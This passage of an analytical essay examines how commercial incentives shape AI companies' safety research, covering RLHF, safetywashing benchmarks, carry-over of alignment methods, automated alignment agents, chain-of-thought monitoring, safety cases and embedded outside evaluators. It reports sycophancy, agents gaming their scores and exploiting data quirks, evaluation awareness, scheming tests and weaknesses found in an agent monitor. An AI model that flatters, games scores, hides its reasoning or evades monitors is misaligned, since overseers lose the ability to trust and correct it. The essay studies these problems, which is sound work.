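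The contrast fits the idea that product needs guide the choice of problems, though the numbers are small and there are other possible explanations, such as medical researchers working at universities. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk, which they think draws attention away from present dangers and towards speculative future ones. That belief doesn't fit well with commercial incentives, because work on dangers from future systems has no customers yet. It fits better with the values that Delaney, Guest and Williams left out.

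Together, the two studies suggest that companies published least on problems that appear only when many people use a product and on problems whose solution would require a different way of building AI. The problems they covered well were mostly faults that a developer can produce in its own laboratory and try to fix by changing the training.

### A method that served safety and the product

The largest category in the 2024 mapping owes much of its size to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to train a system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't write as a formula. In one demonstration, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare about 900 pairs of short clips.

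For a language model, raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices:

*P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))*

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

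*maximise: average r(answer) − β · (distance from the original model)*

The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on answers like the ones raters have seen. Without it, the language model may produce strange text that scores well but that no person would choose. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addressed a real alignment problem. A model trained only to continue text might answer a question with more questions, because questions often appear in lists. After RLHF, it is more likely to do what the user asked and less likely to insult people or help with a crime. The same change made the model much more valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year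 OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT.

RLHF therefore met all three incentives in the 2024 mapping, so companies had strong reasons to study, staff and keep it. It also shows that a commercially successful method can leave part of the safety problem unsolved. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user to a correct one, and customers may buy a flattering model for some time before they object.

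Companies' needs also favour some methods over others within this category. Debate is a proposed way to supervise work that raters can't judge alone. Two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments, and a person decides which is right. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on RLHF and similar methods that were ready to use, and to do less on debate, which might need years of research. Companies haven't dropped debate entirely. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind co-wrote a paper proposing a new version of it.

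### Safety scores that rise with ability

When a method makes a model both safer and more capable, a company can easily present the gain in capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for this practice and examines which safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) would make it easy.

They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled the columns so that every test had the same average and spread. A method called principal component analysis then found the weights *w* that best separated the models:

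*capability score of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ · wⱼ*

This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score meant a safer model. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

*ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n·(n² − 1))*

Here *dᵢ* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The correlation ranges from −100 percent for exactly opposite rankings to 100 percent for identical ones. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly probably measures little besides ability. The researchers treated any correlation below 40 percent as low.

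| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a stand-in for human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
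| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked general capability closely. More capable models scored higher on knowledge of ethics but lower on resistance to flattery, so a company could raise its ethics score while its models got worse at resisting flattery. The researchers recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability.

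The results show that safetywashing would be easy, not that companies do it. In the paper's one clear example from a company, Google DeepMind reported results on a version of a bias test that had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, although its creators had included that version only as a comparison. The sample was also small. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 percent could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70 percent, so the researchers' dividing line is less exact than it looks.

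A high correlation with capability doesn't make a safety property unimportant. A more capable model may really be more truthful. If so, it makes sense to put less research into truthfulness, which ordinary development will improve anyway, and more into problems that persist or grow, as Ren and colleagues argue. This argument works only if the benchmark measures the property people care about. A truthfulness benchmark may not, because a model can learn the right answers to questions about misconceptions without becoming honest.

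The models in the study were already modest when it came out in 2024, so the individual figures are out of date. The 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed another way that capability can raise a safety score, since the model did well partly by recognising tests. If that becomes common, safety scores could rise with capability even when the behaviour they are meant to measure doesn't improve.

### Ngo's two axes

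Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that projects can't be divided into alignment and capabilities research by whether they make models safer or more useful, partly because, as Nelson also thought, few people can predict what an important discovery will be used for. Interpretability, for example, could help an auditor inspect a model and help an engineer make it more useful. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Someone who expects it to be very hard may regard most present safety work as useless or harmful.

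Ngo therefore sorts research by how people do it. His first axis runs from average-case to worst-case work. Most machine learning research is meant to improve a model's typical performance, while worst-case work is meant to prevent rare and serious misbehaviour, especially when the model predicts that nobody will notice. His second axis runs from engineering, where people try to make something work, to science, where they try to explain it. He divides the science into behaviourist research, which studies what models do, and cognitivist research, which studies what happens inside them.

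| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling up models | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

In this table, scalable oversight means supervising work that people can't judge unaided, and agent foundations is the mathematical study of what goals and agency are. Ngo uses "alignment research" for work near the bottom right corner and "capabilities research" for work near the top left, with a spectrum between them. His definition of alignment research is narrower than the usual one, which includes RLHF, because he places RLHF far from the bottom right. He admits that where he places each field is subjective.

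Under this scheme, a project keeps its value for alignment even if the company can also sell the result. This seems right, since Pasteur's work on fermentation was no less scientific for having helped distillers. But commercial pressure can still do harm. Ngo also thinks companies are under pressure to sacrifice worst-case performance for better average performance. He compares this with computer security, which rarely gets done properly unless it is some team's main job.

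Human feedback and mechanistic interpretability, which belong mostly in the middle column of his table, accounted for 50 of the 80 papers in the 2024 counts. Robustness, control and safety by design, which are closer to the right-hand column, accounted for 12. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but in those years the companies seem to have worked mainly on cases between the ordinary and the worst.

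A reviewer of the essay suggests replacing the first axis with one from fragile to robust methods. A fragile method is good enough if people can tolerate each failure and correct the system afterwards, whereas a robust method has to work when they can't tolerate even one. This explains the companies' choices better than Ngo's wording does. A company can tolerate most chatbot failures, since it can apologise, retrain the model and keep most of its customers.

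Ren's team and Ngo seem to disagree about whether safety can be separated from capability. Ren's team wants to separate them by measurement and thinks abstract arguments about alignment have misled the field, while Ngo puts some of the most abstract work in the alignment corner of his axes. Much of the conflict disappears if researchers use measurement to judge benchmarks and Ngo's axes to judge projects. Benchmark scores that rise with every larger model are a bad target for anyone, but a project that happens to improve products may still be the best way to understand a dangerous fault.

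### Three reasons for a missing topic

A company may have published little on a topic because it has no commercial use for the work, knows of no workable method, or has done the work and kept it private. Money could help if the company lacks a commercial reason to do the work, but it might achieve little if nobody knows how to begin. If the work is already done, disclosing it would be enough.

The main obstacle to safety by design seems to be the lack of a workable method. If commercial motives were the only obstacle, universities and non-profits should be making good progress, but they have struggled too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of agent foundations, has moved away from the field because it became pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Companies also have little reason to bet on a replacement for present methods while those methods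 keep improving, but even a company that wanted one would not know what to build.

Control research was missing for a similar reason, and its later adoption shows that such a gap can close. Companies may have had a use for it all along, but they published nothing on it while it was new and formed teams only once an outside group had worked out experiments they could run.

Unpublished work is harder to judge. It probably explains part of the shortage of published research on filters and moderation, which companies use every day. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on the subject in their collection. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a defence helps people who want to get round it. Companies probably also keep work secret for commercial reasons. Delaney and colleagues expected this to affect honesty research in particular, because a more honest model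 is a better product.

Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may have been withholding papers from competitors. Output also fell at Microsoft and at three of the universities, which had less reason for secrecy, so part of the drop may be an artifact of the database.

The counts also missed some work that was public. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, partly because they searched for safety terms in titles and so missed a relevant DeepMind project called "Melting Pot". Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the long reports that companies publish with new models. According to the *Shallow Review*, OpenAI's cards now contain much of its public safety work.

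Of the safety problems left out, emotional dependence on chatbots is the one most likely to have been neglected for commercial reasons. Researchers know how to study it, since psychologists have long used surveys and trials to study similar habits. The harm is serious enough to have led to lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI over teenagers who formed romantic attachments to its bots. Yet Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or relationships with AI in their sample, from companies or universities. If a company found that its product was habit-forming, the finding could drive away users and help plaintiffs win a case against it.

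The record is nearly empty, but in March 2025, at the end of the period covered, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional use of ChatGPT, including a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. So a company can study the question when it wants to, and can let outsiders take part. Universities can run their own trials, but only the companies have the full conversation logs. Outsiders can't tell whether the other companies have examined their logs and not said so, or have never looked.

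## Whether solutions for present models carry over to later ones

AT&T could try a transistor in the telephone network and replace it if it failed. Alignment researchers often want results about systems that don't exist yet, and testing a bad method on one after it is built could do serious harm.

Alignment researchers work on proxy tasks, such as stopping a small model from lying, as a substitute for making a far more capable model trustworthy. This work still passes Stokes's test of considering use, but success counts only to the extent that the solution also works on the more capable model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with research on making models more capable, where developers can train a model, score it, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers have to measure a proxy, such as honesty in a test, and then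 judge what the result means for a model in real use.

Scientists in other fields also make bad judgements, but they can usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. A company that wrongly judges an advanced model safe may learn of the mistake only after releasing the model.

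### A carry-over calculation

A simple formula shows what is at stake:

*progress that counts = progress on present models × share that carries over*

Suppose one team fixes faults in present models and makes 10 units of progress a year, 20 percent of which will carry over to the later system that matters. A second team studies why training produces such faults and makes only 4 units a year, but 60 percent will carry over. The first team then contributes 2 units a year to the later system, and the second contributes 2.4. Because the first team makes progress 2.5 times as fast, the second contributes more whenever the share of its progress that carries over is more than 2.5 times as large.

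The share also depends on how far away the later system is. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every year, and 70 percent of the fixes and 90 percent of the general results survive each change. The table shows how much of a single year's work remains, and how much surviving work each team has if it adds new results every year.

| Changes of generation | Fixes, one year's work | General results, one year's work | Fixes, work every year | General results, work every year |
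|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 17.7 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 22.7 | 23.4 |

A year of general work is worth more than a year of model-specific work from the fourth model change onward. But if both teams keep working, the general team takes ten years to catch up. A team that can start again on each new model needs lasting results much less.

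This assumes methods wear out gradually. Suppose instead that the sixth change is a sharp break, such as a new kind of network, and only 10 percent of the fixes and 50 percent of the general results survive it. The first team would have 2.9 units left and the second 9.4. Timing also matters, because a theory that takes eight years to develop can't help with a system that arrives in five.

Nobody knows what share of the solutions that work on present models will carry over to later ones. Researchers can measure the share between two existing models, but the next model may differ from both in some new way. If they try many methods and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is usually luck, so the method will tend to score lower on any new test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can also hide a method's failure.

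Methods can also fail together. Suppose a company relies on five methods, each with a 50 percent chance of working on its next model. All five will fail about 3 percent of the time if their chances are independent, but half the time if they all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a company could misjudge how its methods are connected and reach a badly wrong conclusion about safety, even if every individual study were correct. They expect the problem to get worse when AI agents do the research, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

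### What automated researchers achieved

Anthropic's experiments with such agents provide some direct measurements of carry-over. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a problem in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. This imitates people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The score compares the strong model after this training with its weak teacher and with the best it could have done:

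*gap recovered = (strong model's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)*

Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents' best method was developed on chat tasks with small public models, and how well it carried over varied when Anthropic tested it elsewhere. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement in Claude Sonnet 4 under the company's production training. Anthropic notes that it tried only one idea at production scale and scored it in a simple way. It also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

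*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader experiment on ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small public model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores and tried again. The rules forbade using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

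Chen and colleagues measured success on three to five benchmarks for each fault, as the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)*

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 percent. The agents improved the scores for all ten faults and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap.

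The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check was loose enough to miss a drop of about ten percentage points, and the winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten faults.

Chen and colleagues tested transfer in three ways. On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for every fault. In audits where another model wrote new scenarios and held short conversations, the chosen methods did better in almost every case. They also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held up.

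This is good evidence that a training recipe can carry over to a somewhat larger model of a familiar kind. But the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger ones were much smaller than GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would have to in many commercial models.

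Two further results show how easily the stand-in can mislead. In one experiment, the agents saw scores from only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. Their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 12 percent. Similar experiments on resisting harmful requests produced almost no overall gain on unseen benchmarks.

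The other result suggests that the share of an improvement that carries over shrinks as researchers optimise a score harder. Chen and colleagues audited four methods of reducing deception, from the bottom to the top of the agents' rankings, on a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top method lowered it only slightly further, to 2.1. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to be sure of the pattern, and the small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

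A separate experiment tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to redo alignment work on each new model. But the experiment didn't test whether solutions carry over, because the agent worked on the stronger model directly. The 65 percent also comes from the type of audit the agent was trying to improve results on.

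The clearest gain from automation is speed. The agents also beat the best human ideas on all seven faults that 28 experienced researchers had tried. However, the humans couldn't revise their proposals, and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150. If agents made the first team in the invented example ten times faster, that team would win with any share above 2.4 percent. Agents might speed up general research too. One commenter on Gao's essay judges ambitious interpretability by what it could achieve with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

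But agents need a way to score their attempts. Chen and colleagues note that some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each attempt slow. Automation therefore helps most with faults that researchers already know how to measure, but much of the worry about future systems is about faults that they don't know how to measure.

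### A safeguard that weakened between two models

Chen and colleagues also had to watch their agents for cheating, and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Anthropic warned that later models might not.

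Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A company can have another model read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try to avoid detection, so it is stronger evidence of what Astra can do than of what it does in ordinary use.

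OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, some of that drop could reflect weaker monitoring, though a monitor can also check a model's actions. OpenAI concluded that the field needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

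Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, had already signed a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". The method works only while a model does its important thinking in words that people can read, and developers can change that by changing how they train or build the model.

Some outsiders think OpenAI has begun to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes anything. The experts it interviewed worried mainly that other companies would follow OpenAI's example and take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They didn't necessarily think the technique had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit,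 urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

The episode gives some support to both research programmes. People who knew why the method worked warned that it might fail, as Gao would expect, but they did so without a full account of any network. They didn't say which model would first weaken the method, or by how much. OpenAI learned that by testing its newest model, which is the approach Google DeepMind recommends.

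### Warning in advance or starting again

Gao expects understanding to give some warning before a method fails. He adds in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that many pragmatic methods are certain to break eventually, and that the people using them are just hoping they will last long enough. In the invented example, he would expect a sharp break, after which only the general results would be of much use.

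Google DeepMind's interpretability team replies that anyone who expects future AI to be wildly different should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety research, including most interpretability. If dangerous systems arrive soon, the team expects them to look fairly similar to present language models. If they don't, it argues, researchers who regularly study the newest models will notice the change and adapt. The team thinks that mostly knowledge of which research methods work will carry over, and that facts about a model far from future systems are seldom useful in themselves.

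The team also doubts that people can predict which basic science will last. It suggests choosing topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of network, such as how a network stores more concepts than it has activations. This rule is reasonable, but it slightly favours Gao's side, because the team is conceding that some general knowledge has already survived several changes.

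Understanding may not carry over completely either. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asked whether researchers might correctly explain a network on each small range of inputs but have no explanation that covers all of them. In that case, an explanation could fail on unfamiliar inputs even in the same model. It is also unclear how much of what Gao's team learned from its sparse models would apply to frontier models.

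Starting again on each model works only if researchers have enough time between the first model of a new kind and the first dangerous one. Google DeepMind's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. It has mostly put off the problem because it can't tell what those models will look like. Waiting avoids work that might target the wrong design. But Astra's looped network may be a step toward such models, and it arrived in OpenAI's most capable model, which suggests researchers could have little time.

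Gao's argument would look stronger if researchers who understood a method could predict which new models it would fail on better than people who knew only its past scores. It would also look stronger if methods that nobody could explain tended to fail suddenly after a run of good results. Google DeepMind's reply would look stronger if simple methods kept working across several generations of models, including a change in network type, with only minor adjustments. It would also look stronger if ordinary tests usually revealed a failure early enough for a team to replace the method before release.

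Researchers could start collecting this evidence now. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so others could rerun the ten winning methods on each new public model, and again after long training on other tasks. They could also test inoculation prompting, since attempts to replicate it have had conflicting results. Both camps would write down their predictions before each round. After a few generations of models, the field would know how often each method still worked and have a record of who had predicted the failures.

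Evaluation awareness would make that record least informative about the most capable models. Gao's case for looking inside a model is strongest for those models, but it depends on researchers learning to do so reliably before such models exist.

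## Letting regulators, auditors and outside funders set the questions

A company usually decides for itself how much evidence it needs before trusting a safety method on a new model. If a regulator, auditor or outside funder decided instead, the company would have to study whatever they found unconvincing, even if no customer cared. In Stokes's terms, the use inspiring the research would then be the outsider's need rather than the company's. Project Hindsight gives some reason to think this could work. When the Defense Department set the problems and paid for the work, companies did directed research about as efficiently as other institutions.

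### From a safety case to a research question

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and suggest that AI companies and governments could use them too. A proposal for "safety case inspired" basic research goes further, making a future safety case the practical problem that motivates basic research, as spoiled alcohol was for Pasteur. Its supporters think nobody can yet write a sound safety case for a very advanced AI system, because tests of a model's outputs don't explain why it behaves well or when it might stop. But they expect that trying to write one will reveal what researchers need to find out.

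They compare this with nuclear power. US regulators expect the designers of a new reactor to show that it would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can test that by waiting, so engineers calculate it. They model the plant, list the events that could start an accident, and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Suppose a cooling pipe leaks once in 100 years, and the main and backup pumps each fail one time in 50:

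*1/100 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/250,000 a year*

This assumes that the pumps fail independently. If every pump failure came from a power supply that both pumps share, they would always fail together, and the risk would be 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000 a year, which is over the limit. Engineers can see from the calculation that they need to know how often the pumps fail together, and they can use physics and the records of past failures to find out. The regulator's guide also sets out which methods and approximations they may use.

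An AI company can't fill in such a formula. It can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous test question, but it doesn't know how likely a model is to deceive its auditors in real use, or whether its safeguards would all fail for the same reason.

The proposal's supporters want applied scientists, basic researchers and policymakers to work together in a "trading zone", the historian Peter Galison's term for a place where people from different scientific cultures cooperate without sharing the same aims or vocabulary. One of his examples is wartime microwave engineering, where physicists' theories improved the circuits, and engineers' way of describing a device by its inputs and outputs later influenced physics. Kelly had admired the same kind of collaboration at MIT's radar laboratory. In AI, applied scientists would write the safety case and run the tests, basic researchers would take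 questions from gaps in the case, and policymakers would set the standard the case had to meet.

An invented example shows how a claim in a safety case could lead to basic research. A company wants a new model to write code for its internal systems, and claims that the model can't sabotage the code unnoticed. Its argument is that sabotage takes planning, the model has to write out its plans, and a monitor reads everything it writes. As evidence, the company told the model to attempt sabotage 300 times, and the monitor caught every attempt. A monitor that missed 1 percent of attempts would do that well only about one time in twenty:

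*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

So the monitor probably misses fewer than 1 percent of attempts like these. But a model that chose to sabotage the code might plan differently from one following instructions, and a reviewer might ask how the company knows the model has to write out its plans. An applied scientist could measure how many steps of a puzzle this model can solve without writing anything, but that answer would be out of date with the next model. The basic question is what determines how much planning a network can do internally, and how that amount changes with the network's design and training. A researcher who answered it could warn the company which future models would invalidate its argument.

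None of this happens unless the reviewer can reject the claim. A company that approves its own case can leave out the weak claim or accept the 300 tests as enough. It could also keep the model away from sensitive code, which would be a good safety decision but lead to no research.

A safety case also covers only one system and usually has a deadline. A regulator who has to rule on this year's model may care as little as the company does about models five years away. It would help to require each case to list the assumptions that might not hold for the next generation of models, so that researchers could start working on those early.

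Safety cases can also turn into paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its recent safety case had missed the fire hazard. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, and had treated the work as box-ticking.

AI companies could meet outside requirements with weak tests. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes AISI's 2025 criticism of tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. AISI said many of the tests lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers who run such tests reply that extreme scenarios show what a model can do in some circumstances. That is true, but those scenarios don't show how often the model would do it in ordinary use. A company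 could satisfy a rule that merely required a scheming test with either kind of evidence, so a reviewer would get better science by insisting on a control condition.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI took up the idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

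Some of the guidelines depend on unfinished science. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds for blocking the training run. To choose a threshold, someone has to measure this evaluation awareness reliably and know how much of it makes a safety test worthless. Other guidelines, such as tamper-proof logs, need only ordinary engineering. All the guidelines concern reinforcement learning, and none cover how the company or its customers use the finished model.

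IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be judged on the case in their performance reviews. Safety researchers would then have readers who could stop a run, but those readers would still work for a company that profits from the model.

By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release, with possible further review by an internal advisory group and oversight by a board committee. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. It doesn't say whether a gap in a safety case has led it to start a new research project. An example of that would be the best evidence that the proposal works.

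### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. These evaluators could read a safety case without depending on the company for their careers.

Anthropic has so far gone further. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Newer evaluators get less access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs approval to publish.

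Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them. Anthropic also withholds details of its models' architecture from METR. It has a good commercial reason for this, but the reviewer in the invented example would need those details to judge how much planning a model can do without writing it down.

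OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tools may have missed | One training run at first |
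| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Faults visible in a model's internal computations during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will check four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last is close to the claim in the invented example, and checking it seriously would probably raise the same basic question. Transluce will also see documents from OpenAI's safety cases. So there is now some outside demand for this kind of research.

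Critics say the access falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. thezvi also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outsiders to assess the practices of all the leading companies.

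OpenAI has kept what Brooks calls the strategic choice and given its assessors the tactical ones. METR can set its own priorities within one training run, much as Bell's physicists could within solid-state physics. This arrangement may well produce good answers, but it does little to get topics examined that OpenAI never offers for review.

Evaluators have still exposed at least one neglected problem. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that researchers lack good ways to understand and oversee many agents working together. Companies had published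 almost nothing on such interactions a few years earlier. The investigation turned the topic into a definite question, but it didn't oblige anyone to fund research to answer it.

More targeted work can find faults that a company has missed. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

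Evaluators can help other researchers only if they can publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports.

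A METR study published in November shows how redactions can make outside research less useful to other researchers. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data provided by Anthropic and interviewing the company's staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the study harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. The second reason is a serious safety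 argument, but other researchers still can't build on the withheld evidence.

Payment can also influence what an evaluator looks for, because an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to ask questions the company can answer comfortably. METR accepts free access to models but no fees. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

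Employees may also be afraid to help evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe the two employees will be less willing to tell an evaluator where to look.

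### Laws and shared standards

A law can require a company to have an auditor. Illinois has adopted an audit law, but the accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary. The accord has had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI presenting its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. But the accord created no audit law that would prevent OpenAI from narrowing or ending its agreements with those assessors.

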